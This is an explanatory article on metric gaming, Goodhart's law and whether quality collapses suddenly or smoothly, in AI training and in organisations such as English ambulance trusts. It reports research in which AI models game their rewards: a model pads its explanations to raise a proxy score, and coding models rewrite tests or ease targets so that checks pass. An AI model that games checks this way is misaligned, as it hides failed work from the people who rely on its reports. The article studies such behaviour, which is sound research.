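# Metric gaming as a cause of sudden drops and apparent tipping points in AI systems and the organisations around them

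## Proxies, goals and what counts as a tipping point

Metric gaming means raising a measured score in ways that don't serve its purpose. Schools, hospitals and sales departments have long struggled with it. It now also affects AI systems, which developers train and compare by score, and companies that count how often their staff use AI. The problem often becomes visible suddenly, when quality appears to collapse after months of good scores. Researchers disagree about whether anything really falls that quickly, and about why.

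*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) shows the basic pattern in a small experiment. The researchers trained a language model to explain the decisions of automatic access rules, which allow or block a request based on ten features, such as the tool requested, the user's role and any earlier violations. Only 124,416 combinations of features are possible, so the researchers could compute exactly which features had settled each decision and score the explanations for faithfulness. They kept this exact score out of training and instead rewarded a proxy, sufficiency, which measures whether the cited features are together enough to fix the decision. An explanation that cites nearly every feature passes this test easily, and over 150 training steps the model learned to pad its explanations. One late explanation cited eight features when only three had settled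 the decision. The sufficiency score ended at 0.940 out of 1, while true faithfulness, tested on rules from outside the training set, fell from 0.731 to 0.667. In a copy trained on the exact score, faithfulness rose to an average of 0.871 over two runs. In ten repeat runs under other set-ups, the model trained on the proxy always ended up less faithful than its control, clearly so in seven, but the size of the difference varied a good deal.

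The *goal* here, what the researchers really wanted, was faithful explanation. A goal is usually hard to observe, and the researchers instead rewarded a quantity they could measure, the *proxy*, which was sufficiency. Padding was *gaming* because it raised the proxy without serving the goal. When an AI system games the score used to train or grade it, this is usually called *reward hacking*. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard people or training algorithms pursue the proxy. More training steps, a more capable model, a wider search or a stronger incentive can all increase it.

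In organisations the proxy is often a *key performance indicator*, or KPI, a figure that managers use as a target. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, studied a large medical-device company in China that required about 5,000 employees to send its in-house AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Among employees who used the assistant at all, 95% sent no more than 220, and 31% of the queries were repeats or had nothing to do with work. The mandate did raise the share of staff who had ever tried the tool, from 14.8% to 59.1% within three months. The company then halved the target at different times in different branches, which let the researchers compare branches under the old and new targets. Queries fell by 30%, and repeated or off-task ones made up about nine tenths of the fall. Sales per salesperson, presumably closer to what the company wanted than query counts,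 rose by 7%.

### Three statements of the problem

The British economist Charles Goodhart gave the best-known statement of this problem in a 1975 article on monetary policy: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it for control. Suppose a government sees that money growth and inflation move together, and the two stop moving together after it starts to control money growth.

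The version of Goodhart's law most people now quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in a 1997 paper on audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) note in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that Campbell's law, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, is arguably older than either Goodhart's or Strathern's statement. Campbell's law holds that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

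Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell make different claims, though people tend to treat them as one law. Goodhart's is about the link between proxy and goal, which can break while the goal itself is unchanged. Strathern's is about the usefulness of the measure and leaves open what happens to the goal. Campbell's includes damage to the goal, so that teaching gets worse as well as the test meant to measure it. The wording also hints at different patterns of decline, though these are turns of phrase rather than measurements. Goodhart's "collapse" suggests a break, Strathern's "ceases" suggests a switch from good to bad, and Campbell's "the more" suggests damage in proportion to pressure.

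### Four ways for a proxy and a goal to part

Manheim and Garrabrant split Goodhart's law into four mechanisms. The *regressional* one requires only random error. If a proxy equals the goal plus random error, choosing the highest proxy values also means choosing lucky errors. A college that admits the top scorers in an exam therefore selects for luck as well as ability. If ability and luck vary equally and both follow a normal curve, an applicant who scores 20 points above average is on average only 10 points more able. The goal still rises with the proxy, but at half the rate.

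In the *extremal* variant, pressure pushes a system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge that reads too low beyond its design limit predicts storm damage well on ordinary days but poorly in a hurricane. *Causal* Goodhart comes from the intervention itself. A developer who uses a wind-speed model to find windy sites and then fills them with windmills changes the wind that the model described. The *adversarial* variant requires a second party with different aims. The usual example, possibly apocryphal, is the British bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras.

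The mechanisms often occur together, so real cases are hard to assign to a single type. Repeating a query to fill a quota, as some employees do, is a mild form of adversarial Goodhart. The padded explanations arguably fit the extremal type best, because a sufficient list of reasons is a fair sign of a faithful explanation until the list contains nearly everything.

Goodhart's law alone does not predict whether the gap between a proxy and its goal will widen gradually or suddenly. In the simple models that Manheim and Garrabrant attach to the law's variants, ordinary noise makes the goal fall short of the proxy by a smoothly growing amount. In one of the extremal models, however, the goal equals the proxy plus a constant *x* as long as the proxy is at or below some value *a*, and the proxy plus another constant *y* above it. If *y* is smaller than *x*, the goal drops by *x* − *y* when the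 proxy passes *a*.

### Training on a reward

Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by scoring its actions. The system chooses its actions by a rule called its *policy*. After it acts, a person or program returns a number called the *reward*, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that earned more than usual more likely. The *return* is the total reward over a sequence of actions, usually with later rewards counting for less. The *value* of a policy, written J(π), is its average return. For a language model, an action is an answer to a prompt. In one common method, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, a checking program scores them, and the algorithm raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

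Because nothing in this loop measures the goal itself, a wrong answer that the checker accepts is reinforced as strongly as a right one. The average reward can therefore climb while correct answers become rarer, a possibility that *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer.) However, a high, flat score does not prove gaming. When Arunkumar and colleagues rewarded only the correct allow-or-block verdict, every answer got full marks almost immediately. No answer then beat its group's average, so 137 of the 150 training steps produced no learning, and faithfulness hardly changed.

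When can a proxy go wrong at all? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal answer. Take a proxy with value J₁ and a goal with value J₂. The pair is *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy and a goal are hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the goal. The paper's example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, whose owner values all three rooms equally. If the reward covers only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is incomplete but safe, because switching from one choice of rooms to another never raises the proxy while lowering the value to the owner. If the reward covers only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning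 the other two rooms, but lower on the goal.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies may choose actions at random, with any probabilities, every pair of proxy and goal is hackable unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. A policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. Outside those two exceptions, some small change in these frequencies raises the policy's value under the proxy and lowers it under the goal.

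This standard is strict, and the paper that proposed it calls it conservative. A proxy counts as hackable if a bad pair of policies exists, even if training would never move from one to the other. A later definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) discusses alongside the older one, starts from a proxy that correlates with the goal under some reference policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the goal than the reference policy. The padding experiment resembles this, since faithfulness ended below its starting point, but 150 steps may not have reached the proxy's maximum. Neither definition involves speed, so neither can be used to predict whether a hackable proxy will lead to a slow decline or to the abrupt collapses that some researchers have plotted in trained agents.

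### Three curves

Arguments about sudden drops go wrong most easily when people say "performance" without specifying whether they mean the proxy, the goal, or the share of outputs that are gamed.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a test environment that records a proxy, a goal and whether each output is gamed. A model must combine a set of numbers to reach a target sum, and it receives two files, one with the puzzle and one with the test that checks the solution. It can solve the puzzle, change the target to something easier, or rewrite the test so that everything passes. The proxy is whether the test passes, and the goal is whether the model solved the original puzzle. An output counts as gamed if it passes the test without solving the original puzzle.

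With a pass-or-fail score like this one, and provided that genuine solutions always pass, the curves obey a simple sum:

share solved = share passing − share gamed.

Suppose a model solves 60% of puzzles. If it then learns to cheat on exactly the puzzles it cannot solve, the pass rate rises to 100% and the gamed share to 40%, while the goal, the share solved honestly, stays at 60%. If it instead finds cheating easier in general and games 90% of the puzzles, the pass rate is still 100% but the goal falls to 10%. Khalifa and colleagues saw both patterns. Some models started cheating after their honest progress had stalled, and others gave up correct solutions they had already been producing. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty checkers in training, uses *plateau* for cases where the true reward stalls as the proxy rises, *divergence* for cases where it declines, and *rebound*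 for runs in which gaming fails, retreats and later succeeds.

Because of the sum, no curve can jump alone. If the gamed share jumps while the pass rate changes smoothly, the goal must have dropped by the same amount. If the goal changes smoothly instead, the pass rate must have jumped, and someone watching the proxy had a chance to notice. The sum is harder to apply outside pass-or-fail scoring. Padding comes in degrees, so the experiment on access rules has no clean share of gamed outputs, only a rising count of cited features. At the medical-device company, the goal could be observed only for sales staff.

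### Slopes, kinks, jumps and tipping points

A curve with a *steep slope* falls a long way over a short stretch, and roughly half as far over half that stretch. At a *kink*, the curve is unbroken but its slope changes abruptly, as when a goal gains a point for each unit of pressure up to some level and loses a point for each unit after that. At a *jump*, the curve breaks, and the fall stays the same size however short the stretch around the break. Researchers cannot always distinguish these in real data. A laboratory that tests its model every 50 training steps cannot tell a jump from a slope that lasts 40 steps.

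Calling a change a tipping point is a claim about what drives the system, not about the shape of a graph. Lamberson and Page (2012), in *Tipping Points*, define a tipping point as a discontinuity between the current and future states of a system, and propose detecting it through changes in the probabilities of future states. In a *direct tip*, a gradual change in a variable leads to a later jump in that same variable. In a *contextual tip*, a gradual change in one variable leads to a jump in another, as when worsening human rights in a country create the potential for an uprising. Lamberson and Page argue that writers concentrate on direct tips, although contextual tips often make them possible. In metric gaming, a direct tip would be a few people cheating and many others following their example. A contextual tip would be management gradually reducing checks until cheating suddenly became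 worthwhile.

Abrams, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, ask for more. On their reading of the literature, from climate science to sociology, a tipping point needs self-reinforcing feedback, a threshold, and persistence, and a change that lacks one of them is not a tipping point in the strict sense. They describe feedback by the loop gain *g*, the amount of new change that each unit of change brings about in the next round:

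Δx(t + 1) = g · Δx(t).

Suppose that each gamed answer leads, on average, to 0.9 further ones. One initial gamed answer then grows to ten in total. At 0.99, it grows to a hundred. The response is very steep but still finite, because it has not reached the threshold of 1. Above that threshold, each round is larger than the last, and growth continues until something else limits it.

Persistence means that the system does not go back by itself when the original conditions return. The technical term is *hysteresis*. For example, water can stay liquid well below 0 °C, but ice melts at 0 °C, so the switching point depends on whether the temperature is falling or rising. The query quota, by contrast, produced an abrupt pattern that mostly did not persist. A graph of the number of employees at each monthly query count had a sharp spike at 200. When the target dropped to 100, the spike moved to 100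 and left only a small bump behind. Employees were responding to a threshold in the company's rule, which required no feedback. Conversely, a tipping point need not look fast, since ice sheets that tip take millennia to collapse.

### Which curve, and against what?

Whether a change looks sudden depends as much on the horizontal axis as on the vertical one. In the branches that switched to the lower quota, the target went from 200 to 100 in one step and queries fell at once, so a chart by month has a clear step in it. Even a smooth response to pressure looks like a sudden drop over time if the pressure changes overnight, and something similar can happen when a laboratory replaces one model with a much more capable one. To show that the response itself is discontinuous, one would have to increase the pressure in small steps and find that the break remains.

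The explanations differ on which of the three curves is discontinuous and what is on the horizontal axis. In one, only the reported score has a break, because the scoring method turns a smooth change into an abrupt one. In another, no curve has a break, and the goal rises, peaks and falls as optimisation continues. In a third, rare but enormous errors in the proxy dominate once the search for high scores goes far enough. A system may also switch from honest work to gaming when it becomes capable enough, so the gamed share jumps when plotted against capability. If gaming spreads because people or AI systems copy what earns a reward, the relevant axis is time, and "tipping point" may be the right term. Finally, the goal may decline for months while the proxy looks healthy, until an audit (a direct check of the goal on a sample of cases) exposes the decline and the reported figure drops in a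 day.

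## Sudden drops that come from the measure

The best-developed argument that a scoring method can by itself produce a sudden change concerns gains in ability. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of the debate that followed, gives the example of three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) got 1% of answers right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

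Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many such jumps came from the scoring.

### The mirage argument

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or digits. Suppose that the probability *p* of getting a single token right rises smoothly with the number of parameters *N*. Schaeffer and colleagues took a standard form for this, in which the model's prediction error per token shrinks as a power of *N*. If an answer has *L* tokens, and errors strike each token independently, then

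p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α), with c > 0 and α < 0

share of answers fully right ≈ p(N)^L

average number of wrong tokens ≈ L · (1 − p(N)).

As *p*, the chance of getting each token right, rises, the average number of wrong tokens falls linearly, while the share of perfect answers rises slowly at first and then steeply. If *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.9 on five-digit answers, the average number of wrong digits falls from 2.5 to 0.5, and the share of perfect answers rises from 3% to 59%.

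Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by having four models of the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When only perfect answers counted, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped as model size increased. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or change to reach the right answer, and the improvement looked smooth. The small models had seemed unable to do the arithmetic partly because the tests were short. With more questions, every model did better than chance.

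They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of at least 220 tasks for language models. Of its 39 preferred metrics, at most five ever showed an emergent ability. Two metrics accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities in a list that Wei had labelled by hand. One gives credit only for an exact match with the right answer, and the other, a multiple-choice metric, only if the model rates the right option as the most probable. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps under the multiple-choice metric disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the probabilities a model assigns and the correct answer.

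Finally, the researchers deliberately produced jumps themselves. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, a sudden "ability" to reconstruct images appeared.

Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper is more careful, and says in its limitations section that language models may have real emergent abilities. It claims only that some of the reported ones look like products of the analysis.

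### The same arithmetic in reverse

The same formulas apply to losses as well as gains. For a task that needs 50 correct steps, such as a long piece of programming or a chain of office procedures, the table compares a rule that passes only perfect work with one that allows up to five errors. Errors are again assumed to be independent.

| Reliability per step | Average errors in 50 steps | Tasks with all 50 steps right | Tasks with at least 45 right |
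|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.5 | 61% | nearly 100% |
| 97% | 1.5 | 22% | 99.6% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 8% | 96% |
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% | 62% |
| 80% | 10 | about 0% | 5% |

When reliability per step slips from 99% to 95%, a worker or an AI system makes two more mistakes on average in a 50-step task, and the share of perfect tasks falls from 61% to 8%. A coding model that learned to skip some of its checks could therefore fail most long tasks while doing only slightly worse on each step. Schaeffer and colleagues simulated a similar drop with ROUGE-L-Sum, which scores summaries by their overlap with reference texts. The score fell sharply when the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%.

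Under the stricter rule, the pass rate falls most steeply at the very top, where losing the first point of reliability lowers it by 39 points. This doesn't quite match the pattern that people complain of, in which quality holds and then collapses. The more tolerant rule does produce that pattern, because its allowance of five errors absorbs the early decline. The strict rule also produces it if the error rate grows tenfold at a time. At error rates of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% per step, the pass rate is 99.5%, 95%, 61% and 0.5%. In all these cases the underlying curve is steep but has no break in it.

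Tests with few tasks exaggerate the effect. At 90% reliability, the true rate of perfectly completed tasks is 0.5%, so a system would score zero on a 100-task benchmark about 60% of the time.

The 8% in the table comes from assuming that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false for real models. If all the errors fell in the same few tasks, 95% reliability per step could mean that 95% of tasks were perfect and the rest were wrong at every step. Explaining a real drop by this arithmetic therefore requires data on the individual steps as well as the pass rate.

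For a customer who needs all 50 steps right, the pass rate is the goal, and a fall from 61% to 8% is a disaster. But it would be a mistake to infer that something in the system changed abruptly. The smoother measure is also not always closer to what people want. Berti and colleagues point out that a model which gives 2724 as the sum of 4237 and 5487 is only one token away from the right answer, 9724, but is wrong by 7,000. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on human preferences, and they knew of no study of whether human judgement itself has thresholds.

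### Crowding at the pass mark

The pass mark discussed so far has had no effect on the results themselves. Once something depends on passing, people try to get cases onto the passing side of the mark, and the records can then show a sudden drop that isn't present in the actual performance.

English ambulance services are a well-documented example. They had to reach 75% of "category A" calls, which might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) describes what happened after 2002, when the government began to rate each ambulance trust from zero to three stars. A trust that reached fewer than 65% of these calls in time got no stars. The government publicly named it as failing, and its chief executive might lose their job.

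Patients' chances of survival improve gradually as ambulances arrive faster, with no sudden change at eight minutes. Bevan and Hamblin cite a Scottish study of cardiac arrests in which ambulance crews had seen the patient within 14 minutes. Only 6% of these patients survived to leave hospital, and the study estimated that arriving within eight or five minutes would have raised the figure to between 8% and 10%. Yet a common view in the ambulance service was that arriving in 8.01 minutes counted as a failure even if the crew saved the patient.

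Inspectors from the Commission for Health Improvement, then the health service's regulator, plotted how many calls each trust had recorded at each response time. In an unaltered record, the numbers decline unevenly, with no obvious break at eight minutes. Some trusts had a bulge just before eight minutes, and one had a large spike there. To measure the break, the inspectors fitted a trend to the calls recorded between 7:01 and 8:00 and used it to predict the number between 8:01 and 9:00. In most of the trusts where they judged the break significant, the actual number lay outside the 95% prediction interval. They concluded that staff in about a third of trusts had "corrected" the times of late responses to bring them within eight minutes. One trust had a spike at every full minute, which came from staff rounding times by hand rather than from the target.

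Response times in England apparently did improve a good deal under the pressure of the target and star ratings, even though some of the recorded times were doctored. The inspectors estimated that the most dramatic corrections added at most six percentage points to a trust's score, whereas scores had risen by up to 20 points since 1999. The number of trusts that met the target rose from three in 2000–01 to 26 of 31 in 2004–05. For less urgent calls, which had no eight-minute target, only one trust reached 75% in eight minutes in any of those years. Wales and Scotland had the same target for category A calls but no star ratings, and both stayed below 60% in the later years.

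The distribution of times cannot reveal every kind of gaming, though. Each trust decided which calls belonged in category A, and the share put there varied fivefold between trusts. Staff at many trusts alleged that colleagues classified calls according to whether an ambulance could arrive in time, although the inspectors found hard evidence of this only once. A government audit in 2006 found that six of the 31 trusts had failed to record response times accurately. The national figure dropped suddenly that year because of an adjustment for suspect records in six trusts, not because ambulances were slower.

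Emergency departments had a similar threshold to meet, a four-hour limit on a patient's stay. Bevan and Hamblin report that some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within the limit. This protected the hospital's figure but tied up the ambulances. In 2009 New Zealand introduced a six-hour version for 95% of patients. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019) notes that gaming of the English targets was already well documented.

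Crowding also makes a score fragile. Suppose 5% of ambulances normally arrive in the last 15 seconds before the limit. A 15-second delay to every journey would then lower the score by five percentage points. If managers concentrate on borderline calls, so that 20% of ambulances really do arrive in those 15 seconds, the same delay would lower it by 20 points. This applies only to real arrivals, since a clerk who alters late times can alter slightly later ones just as easily.

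### Breaks that survive a smoother measure

The ambulance inspectors had the response times, so they could examine more than whether each one met the pass mark. Researchers who doubt the mirage argument have done much the same with language models, by replacing pass-or-fail scores with continuous ones and checking whether the break remains.

Some early evidence of this kind was weak. Translation from French to English seemed to improve suddenly under BLEU, a metric that gives partial credit for matching sequences of words. But BLEU can still jump, because it multiplies the match rates for sequences of one to four words. An output with no matching four-word sequence therefore scores zero. Schaeffer and colleagues show that the standard software gives even a perfect three-word answer no credit.

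Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) made a stronger case in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them on 12 sets of questions after roughly every 43 billion tokens of training. They plotted performance against *pre-training loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, instead of against model size. On eight of the sets, performance improved from the beginning as the loss fell. On the other four (two of examination questions and two of school mathematics problems), all three models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

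For the examination questions, the threshold remained when Du and colleagues measured the probability that the model gave to the right option. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but no model there did better than 0.75, which is the score of a model that knows nothing and gives each of the four options a probability of 25%. A model can improve its Brier score just by becoming less confident in its guesses, so the early improvement may not be the smooth progress that the mirage argument predicts.

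This shows that a continuous measure doesn't always remove a threshold. In the terms used earlier, Du and colleagues found a kink rather than a jump, because performance climbed gradually once the loss had passed 2.2.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found something closer to a jump. They invented biographies, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject and employer, mixed them into ordinary web text and tested whether models could recall the facts. A model with 410 million parameters remembered almost nothing when biographies made up 30% or less of the training data, but recalled 80% of the facts when they made up 40%. More training barely helped below the threshold. A smaller model trained on 20% biographies saw each one about 3,000 times and still remembered almost none. The transition also appeared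 in the loss on unseen text, which is a continuous measure.

Gu and colleagues explain this as a packing problem. A model has limited capacity, and training tends to allocate it wherever an extra unit reduces the total error most. If biographies are rare, capacity reduces the error more when used for web text, so almost none goes to biographies. A small increase in the share of biographies can reverse this and abruptly change the best allocation. The same reasoning suggests that a small change in rewards could move a system's effort from honest work to gaming. Rescoring the results would not remove that change, because the behaviour itself would be different.

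The shape is somewhat uncertain. The 410-million-parameter models were trained on mixtures ten percentage points apart, so a steep slope between 30% and 40% would look the same as a break. The 70-million-parameter models, trained on mixtures five points apart, improved steadily after the threshold. Either way, the threshold comes from training, since it appears under both kinds of measure. The experiment compared separate models, each trained on its own mixture, rather than tracking one model as it forgot.

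### Chance, averages and what a curve can show

Most scaling curves are based on one training run per point. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained 200 small models of each size on an addition task and 250 of each size on a counting task. They varied the *random seed*, which determines a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. At many sizes, the models split into two groups, those that had learned to handle longer inputs than they were trained on and those that had not. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at the size where successful runs became the larger group.

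In one experiment, researchers took a language model with 500 million parameters, erased part of its final layers and retrained it 80 times on news text mixed with 10% examination questions. Some of the retrained models scored near zero because they had not relearned the multiple-choice format, while others scored at the level of guessing or better. Pass-or-fail scoring did not cause this split, because the models also formed two clusters on a continuous measure of error, and a statistical test rejected a single cluster at p < 0.001. The general training loss of the same kind of runs formed only one cluster.

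So the mirage argument fails for an individual model, which has either learned the skill or not, but something similar applies across a population of training runs. A developer who compares one old model with one new one may see a collapse when only the odds of learning the skill have changed. If the chance of a failed run rises from 10% to 30%, most pairs of runs will show no difference, and some will show a total loss of the skill. However, the models tested were small or partly erased, and repeating a full-size training run 80 times is too expensive to check the pattern directly at that scale.

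Averages can have the opposite effect and hide a real jump. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Sun and Wang, who analysed two public collections of test results, one covering 1,186 models and the other 4,569, and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. That counts against a single size at which all models jump. But if each family of models jumps at a different size, the average across families will still rise smoothly. Averaging over sites or teams could hide local collapses in the same way.

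A continuous measure can also miss the relevant change. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a tiny model on Shakespeare. Its vocabulary statistics showed an abrupt shift from fragments to coherent words, while the usual loss curves looked unremarkable. This is a single small experiment, but it gives a reason not to assume that the smoothest available curve is the accurate one.

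*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, think that both camps are wrong to focus on suddenness. In the study of complex systems, emergence means that a system has reorganised so that a simpler description now predicts its behaviour. Physicists can describe water by its pressure and flow, for instance, without following each molecule. Such a reorganisation need not be abrupt, and an odd-looking curve does not prove that one has occurred. As some neural networks grow, their error on new data falls, rises and falls again. Researchers have taken this as a sign of emergence, but the error of ordinary linear regression can follow the same pattern.

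Krakauer and colleagues therefore ask for evidence from inside the network, such as a new and more compact way of representing the problem. They were writing about abilities, and their standard is stricter than an investigation of metric gaming usually needs, but their objection also applies to drops. A pass rate can stay level while a model replaces honest solutions with rewritten tests, and it can fall sharply when the model makes only two more mistakes in 50 steps. To tell these cases apart, an investigator has to examine how the system produced its answers.

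## Smooth decline as optimisation increases

In the best-known experiment where researchers measured the goal on a continuous scale and raised optimisation pressure in small steps, performance on the goal improved, levelled off and then declined, without a sudden break in any curve. The change was regular enough for a short formula to predict.

### A gold model in place of people

Developers often train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and its score becomes the proxy. Plotting the goal against optimisation pressure would require new human comparisons at every point on the curve, which is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score they defined as the goal.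 They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and used their scores as proxies.

The researchers optimised for the proxy score in two ways. In *best-of-n*, a language model writes *n* answers to a prompt and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, the proxy score is the reward, and training changes the language model itself.

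To put both on one axis, they used the *KL divergence*, which measures how far a policy π has moved from its starting point π₀:

KL = average, over answers drawn from π, of log(π(answer) / π₀(answer)).

KL divergence is measured here in nats. If a policy used to spread its answers evenly over a thousand possibilities and now spreads them evenly over a hundred of those, it has moved by log 10, or 2.3 nats. For best-of-n, the standard formula is KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so each tenfold increase in *n* adds about 2.3 nats once *n* is large.

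### Two formulas

Gao and colleagues set the average gold score of the starting policy to zero and measured gains in standard deviations. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The constants *a* and *b* differ between the two methods. Roughly, *a* sets how fast the goal improves at first and *b* how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and declines more gradually, reaching zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

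The table works through the best-of-n formula with a = 1 and b = 0.2, values chosen for illustration.

| d | Answers per prompt (n) | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 150 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 24 million | 0.80 |
| 5 | 200 billion | 0 |

The goal peaks at 1.25, when *n* is about 1,400. Raising *n* to 22,000, about 16 times as many answers, lowers it by only 4% from the peak. Someone who overshoots the best *n* by a wide margin would hardly notice, and losing all the gains would take about 200 billion answers per prompt.

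The formula also held beyond the data used to choose it. Gao and colleagues chose it from data with *n* up to 1,000 and only then ran best-of-n with up to 60,000 answers.

The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model. In best-of-n, both *a* and *b* followed roughly logarithmic trends. In reinforcement learning, *a* was the same for every size, while *b* shrank as the reward model grew, which moves the peak further out. So a developer could use small reward models to estimate how far a policy could be optimised against a larger one before reaching the peak. The effect of the amount of training data was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and above that they improved.

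Normally distributed random error cannot explain the downturn, since it only makes the goal rise more slowly than the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn, and so most of the constant *b*, to extremal Goodhart. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the reward model's training data, so the model keeps rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

Retraining the reward model on fresh labels should therefore help. If developers do this so that optimisation proceeds in *k* equal rounds, and the constants stay the same, the reinforcement learning formula gives an extra b·d·log k at the end. Going from one round to two then helps as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports similar experimental results, in which repeated retraining slowed over-optimisation but each round helped less than the one before.

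### Why the goal turns down

Gao and colleagues found their formulas by trial and error. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) offers a geometric explanation of the downturn for environments small enough to describe completely, such as a robot moving on a grid.

A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, and its value is a weighted sum of these frequencies. With the frequencies as coordinates, each policy is a point, and the points together fill a *polytope*, a solid with flat faces, usually in many dimensions. A reward is a direction in this space, and a policy's value depends on how far it lies in that direction. Optimising the proxy moves the policy through the interior in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face. If the proxy's direction is less than 90° from the goal's, this first stretch improves both.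 At the face, the policy has to turn and follow the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy fastest, which may lower the goal.

A two-dimensional example shows how the goal can rise and then fall while the proxy keeps rising. Suppose a chatbot's answers vary only in accuracy, from 0 to 1, and in padding, from 0 to 1.5. The proxy is 2 × accuracy + padding, and the goal is 2 × accuracy − padding. If both accuracy and padding start at zero, the fastest way to raise the proxy is to add one unit of padding for every two of accuracy. When accuracy reaches its limit of 1, padding is at 0.5, the proxy at 2.5 and the goal at 1.5. After that, only padding can increase. When it reaches 1.5, the proxy has risen to 3.5 and the goal has fallen to 0.5.

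The path is continuous, so the value of the goal falls without jumping, although its slope changes abruptly at the turning point. The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted don't have this kink, because their slope passes smoothly through zero. Practical training algorithms follow the steepest path only approximately, which probably smooths out the kink.

A small change to the proxy between two training runs could still make the final value of the goal jump, even though that value changes continuously within each run. Suppose the developer changes the weight on padding in the proxy from just below zero to just above it. If training runs to the end, the chatbot now finishes with as much padding as possible instead of none, and the final value of the goal drops from 2 to 0.5. Karwowski and colleagues show a similar case, in which the policy "snaps to a different endpoint" once the angle between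 proxy and goal passes a critical value.

To find out how common the downturn is, the researchers generated thousands of small environments, including grids, trees and random networks of states. They paired each goal with a series of proxies, ranging from close to distant. Performance on the goal rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. That figure depends on how they sampled the environments and proxies, so it can't be read as the share of real training runs that go wrong.

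Their main measure of the effect is the *normalised drop height*. It rescales the goal so that the worst possible policy scores 0 and the best scores 1, then subtracts the goal's value at full optimisation pressure from its highest value during optimisation. In the padding example, the goal can range from −1.5 to 2, so a fall of 1 gives a drop height of 0.29. A gradual decline and a sudden drop of the same size have the same drop height, so a large value is not evidence that the drop was sudden.

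### Stopping in time, and what it costs

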